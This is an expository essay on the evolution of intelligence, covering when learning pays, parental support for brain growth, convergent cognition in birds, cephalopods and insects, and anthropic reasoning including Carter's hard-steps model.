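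An invented example shows why both conditions matter. An insect lives for 100 days and visits either a red or a blue flower each day. Flowers of one colour contain a unit of food, and flowers of the other colour contain none. An insect with a fixed instinct always visits red. A learner picks colours at random for its first 10 days, gathering 5 units on average, and then keeps to the colour that has provided the most food. Its larger brain uses 5 extra units over its life, the same amount it gathers on average while sampling.

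Let f be the share of days, over many generations, on which red is the better colour, and let r be the share of days after sampling on which the learner's chosen colour is better. Over a lifetime, the fixed insect collects 100f units on average and the learner is left with 90r. The learner therefore does better only if 90r is greater than 100f.

| Which colour has food? | Fixed instinct | Learner |
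|---|---|---|
| Always red (f = 1, r = 1) | 100 | 90 |
| Set by a coin toss each generation (f = 0.5, r = 1) | 50 | 90 |
| Set by a coin toss each day (f = 0.5, r = 0.5) | 50 | 45 |

The average of 50 in the middle row makes the fixed instinct look better than it is. In half of all generations, the insects that always visit red would find nothing, and one such generation would wipe them out.

Lifespan matters too. If the insects lived for only 20 days and nothing else changed, the learner's gain in the middle case would disappear, and both insects would average 10 units. A long life gives an animal more time to use what it has learned, which is one reason why large brains and long lives might evolve together.

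Real bees follow both strategies. Some solitary bees in the deserts of the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus. Dornhaus explains that they inherit knowledge of what its flowers look like and how to handle them, so they waste little time and make few mistakes. Bumblebees can learn to feed from almost any flower, and even from tunnels and mazes that scientists have built, but a young bumblebee may take quite a while to work out what a flower is. Where the cactus blooms reliably every year, the specialist probably does better. The bumblebee can live in many more places and should cope better if the flowers change.

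The same reasoning explains why sticklebacks that live near the bottom of lakes are very good at finding their way by landmarks, while those that live in open water have not evolved this skill. The lake bottom has landmarks to learn from, but open water has few reliable cues.

To apply the rule, a biologist has to know the environment as the animal experiences it. A cactus bee and a generalist bee can share a stretch of desert, but the best flower keeps changing only for the generalist. Dornhaus concludes that nobody could use a planet's climate and geology alone to predict which animals need to learn. The theory is hard to test even on Earth. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial, but adds that researchers struggle to measure the relevant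 kinds of change and use the word "change" differently in different models.

The theory also falls short of explaining general intelligence. An insect that has to choose between red and blue needs only a simple memory. A more general ability is worth having only if the problems themselves vary too much to be covered by a short list of inherited questions with learned answers.

### Who feeds the growing brain?

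An adult with a large brain may be able to find enough extra food to support it, but a young animal has to supply its brain with energy before it knows how to use it. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem. A young mammal's brain takes a larger share of its energy than an adult's does, because the brain finishes growing before the body. While the brain is still forming and pruning connections, each gram also uses more energy than a gram of mature brain. The young animal also has more trouble finding food, because it is inexperienced, often small, and usually subordinate to adults.

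Arold's argument that larger brains would help to supply the energy they use therefore works better for adults than for their young. Parents can supply the missing energy through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food. If van Schaik and colleagues are right, species whose parents provide little of this energy should have smaller brains, even if an adult would benefit from a larger one.

Several kinds of evidence link larger brains to parental support. In a study of 1,176 bird species, the length of time parents provide for their young evolved together with adult brain size. Birds that hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food have larger brains as adults than birds that feed themselves from the start. Mammal species in which fathers or other helpers carry or feed the young also tend to have larger brains. Among sharks and their relatives, species that nourish their young beyond the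 yolk in the egg have larger brains, although this does not hold for species above 100 kilograms. Across vertebrates, brain growth often slows sharply at about the age when parental support ends.

This evidence also complicates the usual explanations of why large brains are advantageous. Once the bird study accounted for parental provisioning, the links between brain size and factors such as group size, lasting social bonds and ecological niche almost disappeared. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that some of these factors may never have been the main pressures on brain size, or that they depend on the same abilities as good parenting, which the study measured more precisely.

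Cause and effect may run in both directions here. Parents that feed their young well make it possible for larger brains to evolve, and larger brains may make parents better at feeding their young. Van Schaik and colleagues acknowledge that the usual statistical methods cannot separate these two effects. But if parental feeding even partly causes larger brains, then whether intelligence evolves depends on whether the lineage already cares for its young, not only on how useful intelligence is to adults. The researchers suggest that extended care evolved with warm-bloodedness and partly explains why birds and mammals have brains about ten times as large, on average, as those of fish, amphibians and reptiles.

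They also give a reason why selection might favour general abilities. A large brain must help an animal find enough energy to run it and to raise young with brains of the same size, and it must improve survival or reproduction enough to justify using that energy. If one skill helped only with finding food and another only with avoiding predators, selection would favour the larger brain only if it provided both. An ability that helps with many tasks can meet both requirements by itself. The usefulness of general intelligence across tasks therefore matters more to evolution than it otherwise would, but only in lineages that can support a large brain through childhood.

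### Good for the individual, bad for the species?

Klotz argues that even if intelligence helps individuals, its value over evolutionary time is unproven. Cyanobacteria have existed for around 3 billion years, sharks for more than 400 million and crocodilians for about 250 million, all without anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. The mammals that survived had fairly small brains, which grew larger only afterwards, as mammals moved into ways of life that the dinosaurs had left vacant.

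Klotz adds that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Sharks and crocodilians are large groups in which many species have come and gone, whereas *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Klotz concedes that we see only the simple lineages that have lasted, and that many others may have died out. The mass extinctions are also a weak test, because no species alive at the time could have foreseen an asteroid or stored food for the years after it. Klotz notes that brain size is missing from palaeontologists' lists of what helped species survive, but it may be missing because nobody tested it.

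Traits other than intelligence can also endanger their owners. Biologists call it "evolutionary suicide" when selection among individuals drives a species to extinction. Dornhaus mentions sabre-toothed cats as a possible example.

The evidence on brain size and extinction is mixed. Klotz relies on a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which linked larger brains in mammals to a higher risk of extinction through slower reproduction. Van Schaik and colleagues cite studies in which larger-brained primates and birds had more stable populations, which should reduce the risk of local extinction. Both may be right, because a large brain can help adults survive a bad season, while slow breeding makes it hard for a population to recover from repeated losses of adults, such as those from human hunting.

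Even if intelligence shortened the life of a species, it could still evolve. Suppose a mutation for a slightly better brain raises the number of surviving offspring by 5 per cent, but leaves its carriers unable to survive a kind of drought that comes once in a million years. If the mutation isn't lost by chance early on, it will almost certainly have spread to the whole species before such a drought comes, leaving no members without it for selection to favour. Similarly, nuclear weapons appeared long after the intelligence that made them possible had spread to everyone.

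Klotz claims only that the long-term value of intelligence is an open question, which is reasonable. The answer matters less for whether intelligent species evolve than for how likely one is to exist at any given time. If a species like ours evolved once every 10 million years and lasted 300,000 years, there would be a 3 per cent chance of one existing at a random moment.

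## How often has intelligence evolved independently?

No other known species has intelligence like ours, but many animals can solve unfamiliar problems, including some very distant relatives of ours. If these animals evolved their abilities separately, problem-solving is probably not a fluke of one lineage. The strength of this evidence depends on what the animals can do and how much they inherited from the ancestors they share with us.

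| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | about 8 million years ago |
| Whales and dolphins | about 85 million years ago |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago |
| Crows and parrots | 310 to 320 million years ago |
| Octopuses and insects | 550 to 600 million years ago |

Dornhaus gives the date for chimpanzees, and the date for elephants is a typical DNA estimate. Lineweaver (2007) gives the figures of 85, 310 and 600 million years in *Paleontological Tests*. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the sense of time, dates the split from birds to about 320 million years ago and the split from octopuses and their relatives to more than 550 million years ago.

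### What the animals can do

Early research on animal intelligence concentrated on primates, especially great apes, because they are closely related to us (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026, *Development of cognition in corvids*). Chimpanzees make tools, and apes seem able to predict other individuals' mistakes. In a 2016 experiment by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues, apes watched films of a person searching for something that had moved while the person was away. The apes tended to look where the person wrongly expected to find it. But apes add little to the count of separate origins, because our last common ancestor with chimpanzees was itself an ape, and both species probably inherited much of their ability from it.

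Dolphins and elephants are better candidates for independently evolved intelligence, because the ancestors we share with them were small-brained mammals. In the 1980s Louis Herman's team in Hawaii taught two bottlenose dolphins simple artificial languages, one made of gestures and the other of sounds. The dolphins could follow new commands, and they used word order to tell whether to take the hoop to the pipe or the pipe to the hoop. In Thailand, Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave pairs of elephants a tray of food that they could pull in only if both tugged on a rope at once, because the rope slipped out if one pulled alone. Elephants that arrived first learned to wait up to 45 seconds for their partner.

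The crow family and parrots stand out among birds for their intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) mentions Alex, an African grey parrot who could count and identify objects. Scrub jays, members of the crow family, hide food and retrieve it later. In a 1998 experiment, they hid worms, which they prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. After four hours they searched for the worms, but after five days those that had learned that worms rot searched for the peanuts. Crows can also use probabilities, as the researcher Andreas Nieder discussed with Hughes-Castleberry (2026) in *'They reliably chose the statistically more favorable option'*.

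Octopuses have solved puzzles and unscrewed jar lids. Some of the most careful memory tests have used their relatives, the cuttlefish. *Time in mind* describes experiments in which the same signal meant different things in different settings. After a delay, the animals had to choose between identical signals and could succeed only by remembering where and under what conditions they had learned each one.

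Even insects do well on some of these tests. Honeybees can learn to choose whichever of two colours matches one they have just seen, and then apply the rule to patterns they have never seen before. Rock ants inspect possible nest sites while their own nest is intact, and avoid the poor ones if they later have to move. A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

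Researchers disagree about how the animals achieved these results. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) points out that a result can be consistent with memory or planning without ruling out simpler explanations. For example, a 2020 experiment suggested that New Caledonian crows choose tools for specific future tasks, but critics disputed this in 2021. A single success is also weak evidence of general intelligence because, as Dornhaus notes, one cognitive skill in a species is a poor guide to whether it has others.

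### Bird brains and mammal brains

In mammals, much of the processing that supports complex behaviour takes place in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds have clumps of neurons instead, and for much of the twentieth century anatomists took this as a sign that birds act mostly by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that one of these clumped regions, the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), contains circuits much like those of the neocortex, and he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates share, and concluded that the two had evolved separately.

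Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed this question. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which some neurons receive signals from the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), others combine these signals, and others send the results elsewhere. The researchers worked out the order in which the parts of the circuit develop in chicks by injecting embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells.

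Neurons that receive incoming signals form first in the chick's DVR, but in the mouse's neocortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the neocortex combine signals, whereas the last to form in the DVR take no part in the circuit. Structures inherited from a common ancestor usually develop in corresponding places and by corresponding steps, as the outer layer of the cerebellum does in birds, reptiles and mammals. The circuits of the DVR and the neocortex don't, so the researchers concluded that the two circuits probably evolved separately.

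Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued the cells of the chicken's pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. The animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp down signals, but their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged outside the region around the hippocampus. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits from partly different cells. The team also found that neurons from two separate parts of the chicken's pallium become more alike as they mature, so a resemblance between adult neurons is not good evidence of a shared origin.

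In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) used deep learning to compare enhancers in mammals and birds. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that help to control which genes a cell uses. Those of inhibitory neurons were very similar across species, while those of excitatory neurons varied. Neurons in one part of the bird's pallium most resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex, which suggests that birds and mammals at least use some of the same genetic tools.

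Specialists still interpret the results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles had been right, whereas Onur Güntürkün, a former member of Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's view. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, from September 2026, reports that researchers still debate which parts of the pallium correspond across vertebrates.

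The papers also compared chickens with mice, not crows with apes. But crows would be a separate case of advanced problem-solving even if Karten were right, because the common ancestor of birds and mammals had a very small brain and most of its descendants are not especially clever. The papers add that crows and apes probably didn't start from the same ready-made circuit.

In an October 2026 study, two crows judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right while other dots moved at random. They made accurate decisions twice as fast as primates, according to The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026). The results suggest that crows and primates have similar nerve-cell circuits for such decisions, despite their different brain structures (Bassi, 2026, *Crows Can Make Decisions Based on Visual Information at Lightning Speed*).

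### One species with radio telescopes

Other animals share some ingredients of human intelligence, but none combines them as we do. Bees communicate with symbols, and many animals learn from one another. Humans can describe almost anything in language, reason about abstractions, and pass on skills that later generations improve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions how unique this is, because abilities such as tool use occur in many species, but it accepts that humans have them to a higher degree.

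The debate between Sagan and Mayr was partly about how to count this single case. Mayr observed that the animal kingdom has more than 28 main divisions, called phyla. Intelligence, he said, had evolved only in the chordates, which include vertebrates, and doubtfully in the cephalopods, which include octopuses. Within the chordates, he found high intelligence in only one small group of primates. Sagan replied that bacteria and other single-celled organisms had evolved intelligence, because they were our ancestors. Lineweaver objects that Mayr meant the lineages that remained single-celled after splitting from ours, and those never became intelligent.

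Sagan had a better argument. He was interested in any creature that could build a radio telescope, whatever it looked like. He argued that each route to such a creature might be unlikely, but there might be so many that their combined probability was substantial.

Conway Morris, Gould's opponent in the debate over replaying evolution, makes the most ambitious case for inevitability. His *Eyes to See, Brains to Think* (2024) begins with the camera eye, which focuses light through a lens and evolved at least seven times, including in octopuses, vertebrates and a jellyfish. Compound eyes, like those of insects, evolved at least four times. He finds similar convergence in the other senses and suggests that minds, too, may be much the same everywhere. He takes the play, song and tool-making of crows as signs that sentience is inevitable. His 2003 book *Life's Solution* went further and argued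 that humanoids, or creatures that function like them, were inevitable. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that in a later talk he held that animals would never reach human mental abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the book.

The biologist Jerry Coyne rejects the argument from convergence. He argues that eyes evolved many times but human intelligence evolved only once, like the elephant's trunk, which nobody thinks was inevitable. He also denies that evolution fills every available way of life. No snake has evolved to eat grass, for example, although grass is plentiful. PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?* quotes Gould making a similar point, that our kind of consciousness arose once, in a group of about 200 primate species, while there are more than half a million species of beetle.

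Part of this dispute is about how narrowly to describe a trait. The elephant's trunk is unique as a nose, but the octopus's arm is also a boneless limb for grasping things. Likewise, intelligence is common if it means flexible problem-solving and unique if it means language and accumulating culture. Crows are good evidence that flexible problem-solving has evolved independently, but Conway Morris needs evidence that language and accumulating culture have too. Sagan's broad definition doesn't help much either, because humans are the only species known to have built radio telescopes.

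### Do brains tend to get bigger?

Sagan also saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Frank Drake, who in 1960 carried out the first radio search for other civilisations, agreed. He told Lineweaver that brains had grown steadily in all kinds of animals, and that given enough time a planet could produce many intelligent species.

The main evidence for this trend comes from Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and fossil animals. He compared the animals by encephalisation quotient (EQ), which is brain weight divided by body weight to the power of about 2/3 or 3/4, scaled so that the average living mammal scores 1. Humans score about 8. A graph of EQ over the last 200 million years seems to rise steadily towards humans.

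Lineweaver argues that such a graph is misleading because we chose the trait for being extreme in our own species. Elephants that graphed the nose lengths of their ancestors would find shorter noses the further back they looked, and might conclude that evolution favours long noses. To avoid this bias, Lineweaver looks at what happened to the other lineages after they split from ours. In most of the groups on Jerison's graph, including insectivores, monkeys and apes, EQ stayed roughly constant.

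There were three exceptions. EQ rose from below 0.1 to about 0.8 in birds, and from about 0.2 to about 1 in the group that includes hoofed mammals and carnivores. It rose much further in dolphins. Lineweaver attributes these increases to the long history the lineages share with us, which gave them similar ways of changing, and sees no evidence of a universal pressure towards intelligence. But a shared history only explains why larger brains were possible, not why they spread. For that, they probably had to provide an advantage large enough to outweigh their disadvantages.

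The comparison is also rough, because one line on the graph represents only humans while others represent thousands of species, and the graph doesn't show how much those species vary. Still, Lineweaver's argument about noses is a strong reason not to treat our own ancestry as a general trend.

A very large brain can be likely to evolve somewhere even without a general trend towards larger brains. Suppose that brain size in every lineage is as likely to shrink as to grow. Most lineages will stay near their original brain size, but as the number of lineages increases, a few will drift to much larger sizes. The largest brain will then tend to get larger, even if the typical brain doesn't. Drake would be wrong that brains grow in all kinds of animals, but an intelligent species could still evolve, as he forecast.

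### Is there one ability to converge on?

Barton and Barrett doubt that crows, apes and octopuses have converged on a single ability called intelligence. In their view, researchers started from human abilities such as planning and reasoning, and then looked for lesser amounts of them in other species. They point out that biologists call crows "feathered apes" but never describe apes by comparing them to crows.

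They also argue that thinking cannot be separated from the body that does it. In one experiment, a sleight-of-hand trick that relies on thumb movement usually fooled monkeys with opposable thumbs but seldom fooled marmosets, which lack them. Human babies who fail a standard test of whether they remember where an object is hidden can pass it when someone puts weights on their arms or stands them up. If the test measured only a stored idea of the object, these changes to the body should make no difference.

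Octopuses are the hardest case for the view that intelligence is a single ability. Most of their neurons are in their arms, and an amputated arm keeps exploring in complex ways. They are also mainly solitary and short-lived, unlike most clever vertebrates. Barton and Barrett accept that octopuses behave intelligently, but not that they use the same kind of process as humans.

Some of the evidence from birds suggests that convergence goes deeper than behaviour. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that evolved separately in the brains of birds and mammals:

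- many neurons in the regions that combine information
- an area comparable to the prefrontal cortex, which helps mammals plan and control their actions
- a dense supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to the regions that combine information
- similar patterns of activity for holding information in working memory

The review suggests that these may be hard to replace. The October 2026 crow study also points to shared solutions. But neither shows whether octopuses or insects use them.

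A more general reply is that natural selection acts on what an animal does, whatever process produces the behaviour. If different brains let several lineages find food in unfamiliar situations, then selection has favoured flexible problem-solving several times. Barton and Barrett accept that behaviour can converge. They note that complex, centralised brains evolved separately in chordates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects), and that these are also the animals that move in complex ways. We can still count the lineages that solve certain kinds of problem, but their objection means we can't assume that these lineages are all at different stages of a single progression towards human intelligence.

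### Why only humans?

Dornhaus thinks the most plausible explanation for the human brain is sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates or deters rivals. A peacock's tail doesn't help it survive, but tails have become enormous because peahens prefer large ones. If early humans preferred clever partners, intelligence could have grown far beyond what survival required. This would explain why the human brain evolved so quickly and differs so much from our relatives' brains. It would also explain why intelligence like ours is so rare, because which traits become attractive depends largely on chance.

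She finds ecological explanations weaker. Many other large mammals live on the African savannah, but none became nearly as intelligent as humans. Early human populations also did not grow correspondingly as brains got bigger, and may even have shrunk at times.

Another popular explanation is that large brains evolved to deal with complicated social lives. Primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger cortex, but Dornhaus notes that group size is a poor predictor of intelligence in carnivores, birds and insects. Cephalopods also fit the social explanation badly, since *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes them as an asocial, independent origin of intelligence. This suggests that a rich social life isn't necessary for problem-solving, although it may still have mattered for humans.

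*The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) asks whether culture, as well as survival and mating, helped to shape human intelligence. Culture could have done this through a feedback loop. A brain that is good at learning from others has little advantage when they have little to teach. Once a group has useful skills to pass on, such a brain becomes more valuable, and individuals who have one add to the group's skills. This would explain why intelligence grew so far in one lineage and not in others where the loop never started. Dornhaus herself credits our impact on the planet mainly to domesticated plants and animals, cooperation and culture, rather than to individual intelligence.

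She argues that a scientific explanation must predict how intelligent other species will be. Sexual selection does poorly by that standard because it predicts that extreme intelligence will be rare, but not where it will appear. Sexual ornaments are also often much larger in one sex, whereas men and women are about equally intelligent. Mutual choice of partners could account for this, but it is an extra assumption. The cultural account explains more of what is distinctive about humans, but not why the loop started only in our ancestors.

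What we can infer from the usefulness of intelligence depends on which of these accounts is right. If sexual selection made the human brain, our intelligence raised fitness mainly by attracting mates, and its usefulness for solving problems was largely a by-product. Our species would be a poor example of evolution producing high intelligence because it is useful. If culture drove the process, intelligence evolved mainly because it was useful, but only in animals that already had enough skills to share.

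### Inherited machinery

Lineages that evolve a trait separately may still rely on the same inherited parts. Lineweaver estimates that the animals that evolved eyes shared some 3.5 billion years of history before they diverged about 500 million years ago. By then, their ancestors had already evolved much of the chemistry for detecting light. Dolphins and humans inherited even more from their shared ancestors, including a head, a small brain and the genes that control its growth.

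Octopus intelligence evolved more independently, but not completely so. Octopuses inherited neurons from the ancestor they share with us, although they use them differently. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018) reports that octopuses and their close relatives extensively edit the RNA copies of their genes, which changes the proteins their nerve cells make. Mammals do this far less. Yet octopuses also have a greatly enlarged family of genes, the protocadherins, that is important for the development of neurons. This enlargement was previously known only in vertebrates.

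We can therefore learn from convergence among animals what evolution tends to do once neurons exist, but almost nothing about how likely neurons or animals were to evolve in the first place. Lineweaver makes a similar point about heads, which he says evolved only once, in an ancestor that lived 600 or 700 million years ago. Every large-brained animal descends from that ancestor, so none of them is evidence that heads were likely to evolve.

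### Could a crow's brain go further?

A lineage may be good at solving problems and still have no practical route to human-level intelligence. Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. But a flying bird has to carry its brain, so its lineage can't easily evolve one forty times as large.

Octopuses have a different problem because, like other cephalopods, they lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in many vertebrate nerve fibres. They get fast signals from very thick fibres instead. In a fibre without myelin, speed rises only with about the square root of width, so doubling the speed takes a fibre about four times as wide. A much larger octopus brain might therefore need either slow connections or very bulky ones. Most octopuses also die soon after breeding, so their young can't learn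 from them.

Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. They have no hands and cannot light fires underwater, so a larger brain alone might not get them much closer to technology. But Mussini, in *Children of time*, emphasises how recent intelligence is in geological terms, so some of today's clever lineages may not have had enough time.

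These obstacles may not be permanent. Birds have lost flight many times, and whales descend from animals with legs. But each change would have to be beneficial at every stage, and it might also remove the way of life that made problem-solving useful.

### What the count supports

Flexible problem-solving has evolved separately in birds, cephalopods and insects, and several times among mammals. Someone who knew that a planet had mobile animals with neurons, living in varied and changing conditions, could reasonably expect some of them to become good problem-solvers. The prediction would be much less secure for a planet with only bacteria.

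The count does not justify such confidence about human-level intelligence. Dornhaus shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as a chance to evolve it. The success rate is 100 per cent if Earth as a whole had one chance, but about one in 10 million if each living species had its own.

We can't tell from the second figure whether our kind of intelligence was a freak event. If a planet had 10 million species, each with an independent one-in-10-million chance of evolving it, the probability of at least one success would be about 63 per cent. If each species' chance were a thousand times smaller, that probability would be about 0.1 per cent. One success is too little evidence to tell these possibilities apart, especially since we could only find ourselves on a planet where at least one species had succeeded.

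## What does our own existence tell us?

The fact that human-level intelligence evolved on Earth does not by itself show that evolution tends to produce it, because nobody could have observed the opposite result. A planet without intelligent life has no one on it to notice. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect. Similarly, an interviewer who spoke only to lottery winners would find that all of them had won, whatever the odds.

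*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the other, there is no such path, and evolution needs so much luck that it produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both scenarios, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Our origin therefore seems to fit both equally well.

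The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, have argued that human engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence, since unguided evolution produced it. This argument is much weaker if evolution produced it only by extraordinary luck.

Our existence does count against any theory on which there would probably be no observers at all, as Bostrom (2002) points out in *Anthropic Bias*. The part of the universe we can see has very roughly 10²⁴ stars. If that were everything, and the chance of intelligence evolving around a given star were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there would almost certainly be no observers. A chance that low is believable only if the universe is vastly larger than what we can see, or infinite, as some cosmological theories imply.

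### Two rules for observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading proposals with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

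The Self-Sampling Assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which is some set of observers such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Here the class is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, you have no reason to favour heads or tails. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 per cent of people are. So

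P(heads) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101,

or about 99 per cent.

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely. Finding yourself in the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, leaving heads and tails at 50 per cent each.

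The two scenarios about evolution can replace the coin, with all evolved civilisations as the reference class. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you consider the share of these civilisations that would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. That share is 100 per cent in both scenarios, so the discovery gives you no reason to change your opinion about which scenario is true.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also weight each scenario by the number of civilisations it contains. The optimistic scenario has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many, so you should multiply its odds by that number. Even if the biological evidence favoured the pessimistic scenario by 10²⁴ to one, the final odds would still favour the optimistic one by 10⁹⁷⁶ to one.

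Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the relevant observers are those whose evidence matches ours. We see a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, in a galaxy with no sign of anyone else. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would have this evidence, so the assumption does not always favour hypotheses on which intelligence evolves more easily. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it initially seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence appears fairly reliably but usually takes several billion years. Something else, such as the difficulty of interstellar travel, would then have to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

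### The price of each rule

Bostrom's main objection to the Self-Indication Assumption is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which the evidence supports equally. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives an infinite universe any chance should be certain of it. Bostrom rejects the assumption because he thinks nobody can settle such questions by reasoning alone.

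The Self-Sampling Assumption also leads to armchair conclusions, the best known of which is the doomsday argument. Suppose that humanity will include either 100 billion people or 100 quadrillion, and that you are among the first 100 billion. You were certain to be that early if the total is small, but had only a one-in-a-million chance if it is large. So your early birth is strong evidence that humanity will end soon.

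*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* discusses a stranger case devised by Bostrom. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. To get food without hunting, they resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam reasons that it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to be the first two of billions of people, so he can expect the deer. The paper argues that anyone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption has to endorse reasoning like Adam's, and that the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion is much easier to accept.

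A defender of the Self-Sampling Assumption can avoid some of these conclusions by choosing a narrower reference class, but there is no agreed way to choose one. The choice of class affects the answer even in the coin toss. If the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 50 per cent.

Neither the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) nor the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is secure enough to settle how hard intelligence is to evolve. Under SIA, hardly any fact about life on Earth could persuade us that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. Under SSA, evidence from biology and geology can tell us more, and most of the debate about Earth's history assumes something like SSA.

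### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve was about as long as the Sun's lifetime. This is odd, because a star's lifetime depends on nuclear reactions and gravity, while the pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection. One process might easily have been thousands of times as fast as the other.

Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than stars age, we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth. If the two timescales are naturally about equal, their similarity is an unexplained coincidence. But if intelligence typically needs far longer than a planet stays habitable, most planets never produce it. The few that do must produce it while they are still habitable, so their inhabitants will all find that the two timescales are similar. Carter concluded that the third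 possibility was the most likely, and that observers like us are very rare.

To explain why evolution might take so long, he proposed that it has to pass through a few hard steps. A hard step is a transition that human-like intelligence requires and whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose there are n of them, which have to happen in a fixed order, and that each has a small constant chance per year of happening once the one before it is complete. Call these chances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The probability that a single hard step happens by time t is about λt. For all n to happen by then, each must beat the odds, and they must also fall in the right order. Events scattered at random over a period fall into any particular order with probability 1/n!, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. So

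P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The chance that a planet produces intelligence grows as tⁿ, where t is how long the planet stays habitable and n is the number of hard steps. With three hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is eight times as likely to produce intelligence.

Observers see only the successes. Among planets that complete all the steps within a habitable span T, the share that had completed them by time t is

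P(t) / P(T) = (t/T)ⁿ

and the average time of the last step is nT/(n + 1). This leaves T/(n + 1) on average before the planet becomes uninhabitable, which is also the average gap between one step and the next.

Because the λs cancel out, once we know that a planet succeeded, we can learn almost nothing from the timing about how hard the hard steps were. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Three of the locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the rare people who succeed, each of these three locks takes roughly a quarter of an hour. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an average time of a million years would look the same.

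The same reasoning undermines the popular argument that life starts easily because it appeared within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming able to support it. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that if later steps were hard, observers could arise only where life had started early enough to leave time for those steps, so an early start would be partly a condition of our being here.

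Timing does say something about the number of steps:

| Hard steps | Average time of the last one (share of habitable span) | Chance of finishing within 80 per cent of the span |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 3 | 75 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 5 | 83 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 10 | 91 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 100 | 99 per cent | 2 in 10 billion |

Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years. Humans would then have arrived about halfway through, so he suggested one or two hard steps. Later models indicated that the brightening Sun will end complex life roughly 1 to 2 billion years from now. That puts the arrival of humans at about 70 to 80 per cent of the habitable span, which fits about three steps.

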